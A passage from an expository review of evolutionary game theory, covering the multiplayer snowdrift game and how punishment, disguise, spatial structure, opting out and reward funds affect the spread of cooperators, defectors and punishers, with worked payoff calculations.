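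This changes the game even without punishers. A lone cooperator among defectors now wastes its effort, so rare cooperators can no longer spread. If two drivers could clear the drift only by working together, cooperation would spread only from a starting share above c/(2b), or 23% with b = 13 and c = 6. For larger groups where M is more than one but less than N, Souza and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators when the cost is low enough relative to the benefit. Above a critical share, the population reaches a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and below it everyone ends up defecting.

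Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Altruism in multiplayer snowdrift games with threshold and punishment*, added fines to a game of this kind. Their model contains only cooperators and defectors and imposes the fines automatically, so no punisher has to compete with second-order free riders. It tests whether fines deter defectors but doesn't address who would pay for them. They found that fining defectors every time could support cooperation better than fining them only when the group fails. When defectors were fined every time and the fines were large enough, cooperators took over and remained stable.

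Fining defectors only when the task fails cannot protect full cooperation unless the task needs every member. If four cooperators are enough and all five members cooperate, one can stop without causing a failure, saving c/N and paying no fine. Fining defectors every time removes this advantage once the total fine exceeds c/N, which is 0.12 in the example for groups of five.

### Defectors who disguise themselves

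All these thresholds depend on punishers being able to recognise a defector after the game. Wang, Liu and Chen (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the public goods game with individual disguise*, let defectors give up some of their payoff for a disguise that sometimes hides them from punishers. In this model, punishers do evolve alongside cooperators and defectors. The disguise lowers the expected fine, but it also reduces defectors' payoff as a fine would, without anyone having to impose it.

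The same reasoning carries over to the two drivers. If a defector spends d on disguise at each meeting and thereby escapes a fraction h of its fines, punishers keep defectors out when

z > (r − d)/((1 − h)β).

With r = 0.3 and β = 0.5, a disguise that works half the time and doesn't lower a defector's payoff raises the share of punishers needed to keep defectors out from 60% to 120%, so no number of punishers is enough. If the disguise lowers the payoff by 0.15, the threshold returns to 60%. If it lowers the payoff by more than that, defectors are easier to keep out than if they had no disguise.

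Pi, Yang and Yang (2022) studied disguise in the snowdrift game itself in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in N-person snowdrift games with peer punishment*, again with punishment as an evolving strategy. A high disguise cost favoured a population of cooperators and punishers, while a low one favoured cooperators and defectors. Large groups, severe fines and a low cost-to-benefit ratio helped punishers, as they do without disguise. Simulations of large finite populations, which included chance events, gave the same results as the replicator equations.

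Disguise does not solve the problem of second-order free riders. Punishers pay for fewer fines, so their payoffs fall less far below those of cooperators, but the payoffs are equal only if the disguise never fails, in which case punishers deter nobody. In the finite populations that Wang and colleagues studied, punishers had no evolutionary advantage unless they also fined the cooperators who did not punish.

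## Does it help punishers if people interact only with neighbours?

In a well-mixed population, cooperators and punishers meet the same share of defectors, so punishers always earn less than cooperators by the cost of imposing fines. Theorists often replace random meetings with a lattice, a grid on which players play with and copy only their neighbours. Copying then produces clusters of players of the same type, and punishers inside a cluster have nobody to fine. Lowering a neighbour's payoff also helps a player, because success depends on how the player's payoff compares with its neighbours' payoffs. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* makes this point about games on graphs in general.

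Suppose each player on a square lattice has four neighbours and adds up the payoffs from all four games, with r = 0.7, a punishment cost of α = 0.1 and a fine of β = 1. A lone cooperator among defectors clears all four drifts and earns 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Each neighbour gets 1.7 from it, so the cooperator tends to copy them and disappear. A lone punisher in the same place earns only 0.8, but the fine leaves each neighbour with 0.7, so they tend to copy the punisher. In a well-mixed population, both would spread among defectors, and the cooperator would spread faster.

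That example needs a heavy fine. With β = 0.5, each neighbour would earn 1.2 and the punisher would disappear too.

### Why a lattice often lowers cooperation

The lone cooperator has this difficulty even without punishment. It earns 4(1 − r) and each neighbour earns 1 + r, so it earns less than its neighbours when r is above 0.6. In a well-mixed population it would spread at any r below 1.

Hauert and Doebeli showed in 2004 that a lattice usually lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. In their later review, Doebeli and Hauert explain that a lattice raises the share of cooperators only when r is small. At moderate r the share is below the well-mixed value of 1 − r, and at high r cooperators die out. The lower cooperation surprised researchers because a lattice helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where they survive by forming compact clusters.

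In the snowdrift game, cooperators form thin, branching lines. At r = 0.7, a cooperator at the tip of a line earns 1.9 and the defector ahead of it earns 1.7, so the line tends to grow. But a defector in a bend touches two cooperators and earns 3.4, while they earn 2.6 each, so the gaps between branches do not fill in. This leaves long borders where defectors can exploit many cooperators. At r = 0.3, the same defector would earn 2.6 and the cooperators 3.4 each, so the gaps would tend to close.

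### Punishers on the square lattice

Chan and colleagues simulated cooperators, defectors and punishers on a square lattice. For suitable values of r, α and β, punishers flourished and could take over the whole population. For other values, defectors took over, or all three types coexisted.

Cooperators, defectors and punishers cannot all coexist in a well-mixed population. On a lattice, however, cooperators and punishers can have different numbers of defecting neighbours, so a punisher can sometimes earn more than a cooperator. With r = 0.3 and α = 0.1, a punisher with one defecting neighbour earns 3.6, while a cooperator with two earns 3.4.

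Chan and colleagues also found isolated phases, small regions of r and β where the outcome differs from that in the surrounding regions. They traced these to local arrangements of strategies that the lattice keeps stable. With four neighbours, a player's total payoff can take only a few values, so a slight change in r or β can reverse which of two neighbours earns more. In the opening example, the lone punisher earns more than its neighbours at a fine of 0.91 and less at 0.89.

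The simulations show that punishers can win on a lattice. But the final state depended on the starting conditions as well as the payoffs, so these wins alone do not show whether punishers could spread when rare.

Theorists often use the pair approximation to calculate what happens on a lattice without simulating it. This method tracks how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side and estimates all larger patterns from the pairs. Two strategies give three kinds of pair, and three strategies give six. The method assumes that a player's neighbours have no other neighbours in common, but on a square lattice they often do. For example, the players above and to the right of someone are both neighbours of the player diagonally up and to the right.

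Chan and colleagues extended the method to three strategies, but it matched their simulations only roughly. It gave inaccurate shares of each strategy and missed the all-defector and all-punisher states. They attribute the errors to how it handles spatial correlation. Whether the last few defectors die out can depend on the shape of the clusters around them, which information about pairs does not capture.

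### Can punishers spread from small numbers?

Despite these errors, the pair approximation can give a rough answer for rare punishers. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) uses it to derive replicator equations for networks in which everyone has k neighbours. In the main version, a player compares earnings with one random neighbour and may copy them. The paper assumes weak selection, so differences in earnings only slightly affect the decision. A strategy then spreads if its players earn more on average than their neighbours.

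Applied to the two drivers' game, their equations replace the punishers' disadvantage of αy with a difference proportional to

[β − (k − 1)α] y.

Punishers increase relative to cooperators if the fine is more than k − 1 times its cost, where k is the number of neighbours each player has. A punisher bears the cost of fining every defecting neighbour, but when it is compared with one defector, only the fine on that defector helps it. With more neighbours, a punisher has more fines to impose for each comparison, so the advantage disappears as k grows and the population comes to resemble a well-mixed one.

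With four neighbours, the fine must be more than three times the cost of imposing it. The earlier worked example (α = 0.1, β = 0.5) meets this condition. The condition does not depend on the share of punishers, so it also applies when they are rare. Even when punishers are rare in the population as a whole, copying produces small clusters in which, on average, about a third of a punisher's neighbours are also punishers.

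At r = 0.3, the same equations give 90% cooperators and 10% defectors before punishers arrive. Punishers then spread from small numbers until they make up about 14% of the population, when defectors have almost disappeared. In a well-mixed population, punishers would have to make up 60% to keep defectors out. Each later failed incursion by defectors also raises the number of punishers per cooperator, rather than lowering it as it would in a well-mixed population.

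The answer depends heavily on how players copy one another. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* gives Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula for death-birth updating, in which a random player gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to pass on theirs. Under this rule, a punisher's rivals are mostly two steps away, beyond the reach of its own fines. The table compares the two rules when each player has four neighbours and selection is weak.

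| | Well-mixed | Compare with one neighbour | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators without punishers, r = 0.3 | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Cooperators without punishers, r = 0.7 | 30% | 10% | 66% |
| Fine at which punishers gain on cooperators | None is enough | Above 3α | Above 11α |

Under death-birth updating, a fine of 0.5 that costs the punisher 0.1 is too small, and punishers lose ground to cooperators whenever defectors are present. The table also shows that a lattice lowers cooperation under some rules but not all.

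These thresholds are rough because they use the pair approximation and assume weak selection. When players compare themselves with one neighbour, the calculated threshold above which the lattice lowers cooperation is r = 0.5, but in Hauert and Doebeli's simulations the lattice also lowered cooperation at smaller values of r.

A network helps punishers only if its local clusters affect who meets whom. In *Punishment Induces Secondary Cooperation within Structured Populations Facing Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Li and Su analysed players who meet in a mixture of pairs and groups of three, but calculated payoffs by averaging over the whole population. As in the well-mixed model, rare punishers always decline in a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and no steady state contains all three types.

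### How defectors remove the second-order free riders

A public goods game shows most clearly how clustering helps punishers. In *Punish, but not too hard*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) placed equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and punishers at random on a square lattice. Every player took part in five overlapping groups of five, and each group multiplied its contributions by 3.8 and shared them equally. Without punishers, cooperators survive alongside defectors on this lattice only if the factor is above 3.74, so 3.8 is barely enough.

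In one run, with a punishment cost of 0.2 and a fine of 0.3, defectors spread almost everywhere at first because the random mixture surrounded them with contributors to exploit. A few islands of cooperators and punishers survived. Inside an island there was nobody to fine, so the two types earned the same and copied each other at random. Because the islands were small, each soon consisted of only one type.

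From then on, cooperators and punishers rarely met. Both had to defend their borders against defectors, and punishers did this better because their fines lowered the earnings of neighbouring defectors. Defectors overran the islands of plain cooperators, while the islands of punishers grew into the defectors' territory. In the end, only punishers and some defectors remained on the lattice. With a cost of 0.1, a fine above about 0.33 removed the defectors as well.

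Most of the benefit of the fines stays near the punishers, so plain cooperators elsewhere on the lattice cannot free-ride on it.

In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions*, which also uses a public goods game, defectors can die out before the plain cooperators do if the fine is high enough. Once the defectors are gone, cooperators and punishers earn the same, and their clusters change so slowly that the two seem to coexist. Punishers eventually win because they are already in the majority when the defectors disappear. They win considerably faster if rare mutations bring back a few defectors.

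This mechanism probably works less well in the snowdrift game when r is low. It relies on defectors destroying clusters of plain cooperators, but a snowdrift cooperator with defecting neighbours often earns more than those neighbours do. Plain cooperators can then stop defectors from spreading into their clusters, which would fit the three-way coexistence that Chan and colleagues found. The two games are more alike at high r, where defectors can eliminate cooperators on a lattice.

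Punishers were common at the start of these simulations, making up a third of the population in one study and a quarter in the other, where another quarter were defectors who also punished. The second study reports that the final shares do not depend on the starting ones if the lattice is large enough. But it also suggests that when punishment first evolved, it would not be advantageous initially and would spread only after enough punishers had appeared close together by chance. A large random lattice with a quarter punishers contains many such groups from the beginning, whereas one might take a long time to form in a population with only a few scattered punishers.

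Helbing and colleagues also replaced the punishers with defectors who fine other defectors. These players survived by exploiting cooperators, and in return protected them from ordinary defectors. This worked only when the fine was moderate and punishing reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly. When fines were very large, the punishing defectors eliminated one another, and the population behaved as it would without punishment. This upper limit on the fine does not apply to punishers who cooperate.

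### When neighbours do not help punishers

A weak fine can do more for cooperation in a well-mixed population than on a network. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki calculated this for a public goods game in groups of five, with a contribution of 1, a factor of 3 and a punishment cost of 0.7. In a well-mixed population, punishers who are already common can prevent a takeover by defectors if the fine is above 0.10, but on a network where each player has four neighbours, the fine must exceed 0.24. The network supports cooperation better than random mixing only when the fine is above 0.9.

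Even then, the outcome depends on the starting shares until the fine reaches 4.63, at which point a few punishers can displace a population of defectors. The equations also imply that punishers increase relative to plain cooperators, the second-order free riders, only when the fine is above about 4.0. With fines between 0.9 and 4.0, the network therefore helps punishers who are already common, but rare punishers still decline relative to the free riders. A fine of 4 is four times the contribution a defector withholds, and each punisher in the group imposes it.

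Punishers can also nearly vanish from a lattice even when they start out common. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) compared ordinary punishers with punishers who double both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contribute. The two types of punisher, cooperators and defectors each started with a quarter of the lattice.

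With a factor of 2.5 and a cost of 0.4, defectors lost their dominance at a fine of about 0.46 when the context-sensitive punishers fined more heavily in groups with many contributors. When the punishers instead doubled their fines in groups with few contributors, the fine had to reach 0.54. Heavier fines where contributors were already common protected the edges of cooperative clusters, while fines deep inside clusters of defectors changed little.

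But with a factor of 4.0, cooperators and defectors can coexist on the lattice without punishment, much as they do in the snowdrift game. At a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9, the population ended with about 51% cooperators and 48% defectors. The two types of punisher together started with half the lattice, but the ordinary ones died out and the context-sensitive ones fell to 0.6%. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff more than the defector's, so punishment might still succeed at a lower cost. But the result shows that neither a lattice nor a large initial share can make up for a poor ratio of fine to cost.

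*Role of mutual punishment in the snowdrift game* (2015) studies a different arrangement, in which neighbours punish each other whenever their strategies differ. Everyone punishes, so no separate type of punisher has to spread. This raised cooperation when the temptation to defect was small and lowered it when the temptation was large, in well-mixed populations and on networks. With large fines, the share of cooperators dropped abruptly from 1 to 0 as the temptation increased.

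The two drivers' payoffs may explain why. If both drivers lose 0.8 whenever only one of them shovels, then at r = 0.3 a lone cooperator among defectors earns −0.1 per meeting, while the defectors earn 0 from one another. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5, while the cooperators earn 1 from one another. Neither type can invade the other, so large mutual fines preserve whichever behaviour is already common, including defection.

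## What else could give rare punishers a start?

A lattice changes whom punishers meet. Other models keep meetings random but drop a different assumption, such as that fined defectors keep defecting. People who fine someone usually hope the person will change, and if the person does, the punisher may earn back the cost of punishing.

### Defectors who respond to fines

Suppose that the same two drivers get stuck together again and again, and that a defector, once fined, shovels at every later meeting with the driver who imposed the fine. A punisher pays α once. At each later meeting it earns 1, while a cooperator with the same partner would still do all the work and earn 1 − r. After T further meetings, the punisher is ahead of the cooperator by

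rT − α.

With r = 0.3 and α = 0.1, one further meeting earns the punisher three times the cost of imposing the fine. Cooperators and defectors earn the same in the stable mixture, so a rare punisher who earns more than cooperators earns more than both and spreads. The defector also has a reason to give in if the fine is larger than r.

A driver could also pressure a partner by refusing to shovel, but each refusal would lower the driver's payoff by 0.7, compared with 0.1 for imposing a fine. In larger groups, a refusal also hurts every member, including those who did their part.

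*When Punishment Pays*, a 2013 paper by Gilbert Roberts of Newcastle University, works out when fines pay for themselves in groups that stay together for many rounds. The symbols need defining afresh. Here p is what a punisher pays to fine someone once, and q is what the fined player loses. One act of cooperation has a net cost of c to the player who does it and brings b to each other member of the group. Roberts assumes that defectors cooperate whenever they have lost more to fines than they have spent on cooperating. A fine of q therefore buys q/c acts of cooperation, each worth b to the punisher, and punishing pays if

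qb/c > p.

In a typical experiment, three people contribute to a pool that doubles their contributions and shares them equally. A contribution of 1 returns 2/3 to each member, so b = 2/3 and c = 1/3. If a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from a defector, the fine equals the defector's net cost of cooperating nine times, which would give the punisher 6 in total. The punisher gains this much only if at least nine rounds remain and the defector would not have cooperated in them anyway.

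Roberts also simulated populations that began with only non-punishing defectors and in which cooperating and punishing could evolve separately. Punishers stayed very rare when defectors ignored fines, but when defectors responded to them, punishers rose to about 51% of the population and cooperation to 94%, and both stayed there. Four rounds per group gave almost as much cooperation as twenty, but with a single round punishers made up only about 2%. Across nine combinations of fine and return on contributions, cooperation passed 80% in all six where qb/c was larger than p and stayed at about 1% or less in the other three.

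In one of those six cases, the pool shared out contributions without multiplying them, so the group gained nothing, but cooperation still reached 96%. A punisher profits from a third of someone else's contribution whether or not contributing creates any value, so punishers can spread this way without making the group better off.

The punisher's advantage also depends on whom a reformed defector cooperates with. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, simulated players who remembered who had fined them. Being fined led a player to cooperate only in groups that included the punisher, though players could also cooperate regardless of past fines, with a probability that evolved separately. Each player's probability of punishing also evolved, and a fine cost the punisher slightly more than it cost the target.

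In one run with groups of five, the average probability of punishing rose from 10% to about 20%. At that rate, a defector facing four other players had a 59% chance of a fine. Players came to cooperate about 90% of the time even without a past punisher present. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the memory, punishing fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that punishing persists because players respond to fines, but weaker evidence about rare punishers, because everyone started with around a 10% chance of punishing.

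Fines may not always make offenders cooperate, though they seem to in cleaner wrasse. Roberts cites a study in which males punished females who cheated a shared client fish. The females then became more cooperative, and the males were less likely to lose the client. People often retaliate instead, as the biologist Nichola Raihani notes in the abstract of a talk. Roberts allows for retaliation by letting both sides lose 1 in the exchange. The punisher in the earlier example still gets back 2, but only if the fined player eventually gives in.

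### When one punisher is enough

When a fine makes a defector cooperate, everyone in the group benefits, including members who fined nobody. If one fine is enough, each member would rather someone else impose it, but would rather impose it than have nobody do so. Punishing is then itself a snowdrift game. With more than two potential punishers, it becomes a volunteer's dilemma. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, define this as a game in which everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers and bears a private cost. Raihani and Bshary (2011) treat punishment this way in *The evolution of punishment in n-player public goods games*.

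Roberts calculates the result for a group of one responsive defector and two people who could punish. Everyone starts with 1. A punisher earns 1 − p + qb/c whatever the other person does. A non-punisher earns 1 + qb/c if the other person punishes and 1 if not. The two types earn the same when the share of punishers is

1 − p/(qb/c).

For p = 1, q = 3 and b = c, this is 2/3. When punishers are rare, a punisher earns 3 and a non-punisher earns 1, so punishers spread. If everyone punished, a non-punisher would earn 4 and a punisher would still earn 3, so punishers never take over completely.

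In Roberts' simulation with the same values, punishers levelled off at about 42%. The formula probably overestimates their share because it assumes every group contains a defector. In the simulation, 95% of players were cooperators by then, so punishers had few people to reform.

With m potential punishers, the same reasoning gives 1 − (pc/qb)^(1/(m − 1)) as the share of punishers at which both types earn the same. The table keeps the cost at 1 and the gain from a reformed defector at 3.

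| People who could punish | Share of punishers | Chance that nobody punishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% |

A defector is more likely to go unpunished when there are ten potential punishers than when there are two. Still, punishers never disappear, because the rarer they are, the less a non-punisher can count on someone else to punish.

None of this helps punishers in the basic snowdrift model. In a volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gains more than they lose by volunteering, even when nobody else helps. In the basic model, a fined defector defects again next time, so a lone punisher loses α and gets nothing back. Assuming that one punisher is enough doesn't change this, because that punisher would still do better by not punishing.

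According to Krasnow and colleagues, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar conclusion in 1992. In their model, punishers, plain cooperators and defectors could coexist if fining defectors turned them into cooperators and so gave the punisher a long-term profit. If punishing benefited the group but was a net loss to the punisher, selection removed it.

### Cooperators who all punish

Another way to help punishers is to rule out cooperators who don't punish. Rocha does this in *Cooperation in the two-population snowdrift game with punishment enforced through different mechanisms*. The model has two populations, here called hill drivers and valley drivers, and drivers meet only drivers from the other population.

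Without punishment, 70% cooperators on each side is an unstable equilibrium at r = 0.3. If slightly more than 70% of valley drivers shovel, hill drivers earn more by staying in their cars, so fewer of them shovel. That makes shovelling more worthwhile in the valley, and the process continues until every valley driver shovels and no hill driver does. If slightly fewer than 70% of valley drivers shovelled at the start, the roles would be reversed.

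Valley drivers then earn 0.7 per meeting and hill drivers 1.3. The average is 1, the same as under full cooperation, because somebody always clears the drift. Unlike in a single population, there are therefore no lost earnings for punishment to recover, and it can only spread the work more evenly.

Rocha first adds punishers as a third type, and rare ones do even worse than before. In the valley every opponent is a defector, so their share shrinks at rate α, which is 0.1 in the worked example instead of 0.03. In the second version every cooperator fines each defector it meets with a fixed probability p (no longer Roberts' cost of punishing). Rocha calls this punishment efficient if

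pβ > r and pα < 1 − r.

These are the earlier conditions for punishers who fine every defector, with the fine and its cost multiplied by p. If both populations punish efficiently, cooperators take over both, however rare they are at the start. With r = 0.3, α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, cooperators have to fine more than 60% of the defectors they meet.

If only one population punishes efficiently, that population can end up doing none of the work. Suppose that hill cooperators fine 70% of the defectors they meet and valley cooperators fine 50%. The valley's fines are too weak to stop hill drivers from defecting, so everyone on the hill ends up defecting while everyone in the valley shovels.

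The main weakness of this approach is that it excludes second-order free riders, who cooperate without punishing or punish less often than the rest of their population. Someone who punished with a lower probability p′ would do the same work for the same benefit and earn (p − p′)αy more, where y is the share of defectors they meet. Whenever defectors were present, selection would lower the average probability of punishing, and once it fell below r/β, defectors could spread again.

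The assumption would be reasonable if people could not cooperate without punishing. Krasnow and colleagues let the tendencies to cooperate and to punish evolve separately and found no correlation between them within populations.

### Freedom to stay out

In the models so far, everyone has had to play. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) adds people who stay out of a public goods game and live on a small fixed income. Its main example draws random groups of five from a population of 100. Each participant can contribute 1, and the contributions are tripled and shared among the participants. Someone who stays out gets 1, which is more than the 0 each participant gets if nobody contributes but less than the 2 each gets if everyone does.

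Without punishers, the population cycles between three strategies. Defectors displace cooperators, and people who stay out displace defectors. Once most people stay out, the few who take part form small groups, where contributors get back more than they put in. In a group of two, for example, they get back 1.5 for each 1 they contribute. Cooperators then spread, groups grow and defectors return.

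Punishers can break this cycle because they too can spread when groups are small and there are few defectors to fine. Hauert and colleagues assumed that new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. In a population of people who stay out, a lone cooperator and a lone punisher each have a 7% chance of taking over.

A population of cooperators doesn't last long, because each lone defector that appears has an 8% chance of taking over. Defectors have practically no chance of taking over a population of punishers. Only a cooperator can replace the punishers, and because the two earn the same, its chance in a population of 100 is 1%, the same as for any newcomer that spreads by luck alone. Punishers therefore get repeated chances to take over, and when they do, they stay for a long time. Over the long run, the population consisted of punishers 72%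 of the time. When participation was compulsory, it consisted of defectors almost all the time.

In an infinitely large population, punishers can't get a start by chance. Cooperators and punishers both spread among people who stay out of the game, but cooperators gain on punishers as soon as there are defectors to fine. Hauert and colleagues describe the dynamics in infinite populations as inconclusive. In *Punishing and Abstaining for Public Goods*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) found that an infinite population could end up in either of two states, depending on where it started.

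Much of this may not carry over to the two drivers. Suppose both drivers get a fixed income if either stays at home. That income has to exceed 1 − r² for anyone to abandon the stable mixture, and it has to be below 1 for full cooperation to remain attractive. The range is only 0.91 to 1 at r = 0.3, but it widens to 0.36 to 1 at r = 0.8.

The assumption that one type replaces another before the next appears is also a problem in the snowdrift game, because cooperators and defectors coexist. Their mixture can last a very long time unless the population is small or selection is weak. The next punisher would usually arrive in that mixture, where it loses αr.

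Even in the public goods game, the result depends on who may fine whom. When Hauert and colleagues let punishers also fine people who stayed out, the punishers' share of the time fell from 72% to 40%, because they found it harder to get started. Rand and Nowak (2011) let every type punish, including defectors, in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* reports that punishment then no longer raised cooperation, and that selection favoured a good deal of antisocial punishment, in which players fine those who contribute.

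Opting out may also affect the people who remain. Someone who switches to a private hospital shortens the queue at the public one, while a lead developer who quits a software project damages it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, added such effects to the model and tried 10,000 random combinations of parameters for each of several cases. If leaving carried a penalty, punishers were nearly absent in the vast majority of combinations. If leaving brought a benefit, they either flourished or failed completely.

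With a factor of 3 and an income of 1 for leaving, punishers averaged 86% of the population in the long run when leavers had no effect on the rest. They averaged 88% when each leaver added 1 to the pool, but only 13% when each leaver removed 1, because most of the population then stayed out.

Helpful leavers can also hurt punishers' chances. With an income of 0.5 for leaving and each leaver adding 1 to the pool, defectors took over entirely. Those who stayed shared what the leavers had added, so even a group of defectors did better than the leavers, and the cycle that gave punishers their chances never started. According to Song and colleagues, punishers dominate in this case only if the income for leaving is at least about 0.6. Harmful leavers make staying among defectors worse, so punishers could sometimes persist even if leaving carried a penalty.

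### Returns that depend on how many contribute

In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (July 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues keep participation compulsory but let the multiplication factor depend in any way on how many group members contribute. They found that only the factor's value in groups where everyone contributes affects the long-run shares of cooperators, defectors and punishers.

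This is because contributors and defectors are equally often in groups of five with one, two, three or four contributors, averaged over every possible mixture of the two types in the population. The returns in those groups therefore benefit both types equally, while only contributors are ever in groups with five contributors.

In the model, punishers also have a larger long-run share than cooperators, whatever the return, as long as the fine exceeds the cost of punishing. In an example with 100 players, groups of five, a fine of 0.1 and a punishment cost of 0.01, the punishers' share is about two percentage points larger. Punishers exceed one third of the population once the factor in full groups is above roughly 4.3, while cooperators need 5.2, the same as without punishment.

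This apparent solution to the second-order free-rider problem depends largely on the assumptions. Selection is weak and new strategies are rare, so the population never contains more than two types at once. Cooperators and punishers earn the same when no defectors are present, and punishers do better against defectors alone than cooperators do. A cooperator can profit from a punisher's fines only when all three types are present, which never happens under these assumptions.

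The cancellation also shows how far the model is from the usual snowdrift game. When one person can do the whole job, the first contribution is very valuable and the fifth adds little. The high value of the first contribution is why cooperators and defectors coexist, but it makes no difference here. With stronger selection, the population would spend most of its time near the stable mixture, and the average over all possible mixtures would no longer describe it.

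### Punishing only when enough others will

A lone punisher could also avoid most of the cost by waiting for support. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) modelled this in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In their groups of 18, punishers first send a costly signal that they are willing to punish, and they go ahead only if enough others signal too. Each punisher's cost also falls as more take part. Two punishers each bear a quarter of the cost one would bear alone, and four each bear a sixteenth.

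Non-punishers in this model defect at first but cooperate after being fined, so punishers gain from the switch, as they do in Roberts' model. The gain comes from groups with exactly the number of punishers needed, where cooperation would collapse if any one of them stopped punishing. Players who cooperate but leave the punishing to others can enter the population and replace those non-punishers, while the share of punishers stays roughly the same.

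In the model by Boyd and colleagues, coordination alone does not let rare punishers spread. When groups form at random, a rare punisher is usually the only one in its group. Signalling lowers its payoff and brings no support, so it does worse than everyone else. Punishers spread from small numbers only when Boyd and colleagues made members of a group slightly more alike than chance, with a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. At that relatedness, rare punishers spread when a contribution gave the group four times what the contributor gave up and punishers required support from at most three others. When a contribution gave the group only twice what the contributor gave up, rare punishers failed whatever support they required.

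Roberts objects that if people can agree to punish, they could agree to cooperate instead, and punishment would be redundant. That doesn't seem to follow, because the signals only establish whether there are enough punishers, and non-punishers cooperate because they have been punished, without having agreed to anything. But signalling has to lower the sender's payoff enough to make bluffing unprofitable, and a rare punisher has to bear that loss alone.

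Under the same rule, a lone punisher in a snowdrift group would pay for the signal but not for fines. In the earlier example, with groups of five and α = 0.1, fines cost a lone punisher about 0.29 per game. A signal with a small cost would let the punisher avoid most of that loss, but the punisher would still earn less than cooperators unless punishers shared groups more often than chance.

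## Can rewards spread where punishment cannot?

Rewarders face second-order free riders, as punishers do. Whether rewarders spread depends mostly on how much of what they give comes back to them.

### Rewards paid directly to a partner

Suppose a rewarder pays α whenever the other driver shovels, and that driver receives ρ. Let z now stand for the share of rewarders. Cooperators and rewarders are equally likely to receive ρ from a partner, so they differ only in what rewarders pay out:

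f_R − f_C = −α(1 − y).

In the stable mixture at r = 0.3, 70% of partners shovel. With α = 0.1, rare rewarders therefore shrink at a rate of 0.07, compared with 0.03 for rare punishers. When r is above 0.5, rewarders shrink more slowly than punishers, because most partners then defect and receive no reward. At r = 0.8, rewarders shrink at a rate of 0.02 and punishers at 0.08, so neither type spreads.

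Peer rewarders also do worse than punishers when they are common. Punishing no longer lowers a punisher's payoff once the defectors have gone, whereas rewarding then lowers a rewarder's payoff at every meeting. The ratio of rewarders to cooperators keeps falling as long as some players shovel, which is always the case in the two-driver game. Peer rewarders therefore die out from any starting mixture that contains cooperators.

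A reputation for rewarding can help rewarders spread. In *Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding*, other players may learn who gives rewards. If defectors recognise a rewarder and ρ is larger than r, they earn more by shovelling and collecting the reward. The rewarder then earns 1 − α at every meeting, while everyone else earns 1 − r², so rewarders spread if α is below r². At r = 0.3 that limit is 0.09, so the usual example of α = 0.1 is slightly too high. Reputation helps punishers more, because a known punisher whose fine is larger than r never has to impose it and earns 1.

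Neighbours can help too, but only where defectors are common. The network equations of Wang and colleagues, which gave punishers an advantage when the fine was more than three times its cost, can also describe peer rewards. With four neighbours and weak selection, rewarders gain on cooperators if

(ρ − α)y > 4α(1 − y).

At r = 0.3, only 10% of the players on such a network defect before rewarders arrive, and rewarders can spread only if the reward is worth more than 37 times its cost. At r = 0.7, 90% defect, and a reward worth 1.44 times its cost is enough.

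Simulations of a public goods game on a lattice fit this pattern. *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2010) found that peer rewards helped especially when cooperation produced little extra value. Moderate rewards sometimes worked better than high ones, because the three strategies began to displace one another in turn. The inequality may explain these cycles. As rewarders displace defectors, they lose their advantage over cooperators who do not reward, and defectors can return. Wang and colleagues found similar cycles with strong rewards, which kept defectors from taking over the network.

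### A fund that pays its contributors back

A peer rewarder's money always goes to someone else. A pool rewarder can get some or all of it back.

Suppose each rewarder pays s into a fund before the drivers decide whether to shovel. The fund multiplies each payment by m and splits the proceeds equally between the drivers who shovel. If only one driver shovels, that driver gets everything. The table shows a rewarder's net gain from the fund when s = 0.25 and m = 1.75.

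| Partner | Rewarder's gain from the fund | Cooperator's gain in the same place | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0.188 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Cooperator | −0.031 | 0 | −0.031 |
| Rewarder | 0.188 | 0.219 | −0.031 |

Rewarders gain most when they meet defectors, who get no share. When the partner shovels, half of the rewarder's multiplied payment goes to the partner, and the half that comes back is worth less than the payment. Averaged over all partners, the difference is

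f_R − f_C = s[m(1 + y)/2 − 1].

In the stable mixture, where y = r, rewarders spread from small numbers if m is larger than 2/(1 + r). At r = 0.3 the threshold is 1.54, so a fund with m = 1.75 lets rare rewarders grow at a rate of 0.034. At r = 0.8 the threshold is only 1.11. Rewarders therefore spread most easily in games with high r, where the original mixture wastes the most and punishers decline fastest.

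As rewarders spread, shovelling becomes more profitable and defectors become rarer. Rewarders lose their advantage over cooperators when the share of defectors falls to 2/m − 1. The population settles at 14.3% defectors, 13.9% cooperators and 71.8% rewarders, and everyone earns 1.11 instead of 0.91. If defectors became rarer still, cooperators would do better than rewarders, so the fund would shrink and defecting would become profitable again. A population of punishers, cooperators and defectors has no such equilibrium.

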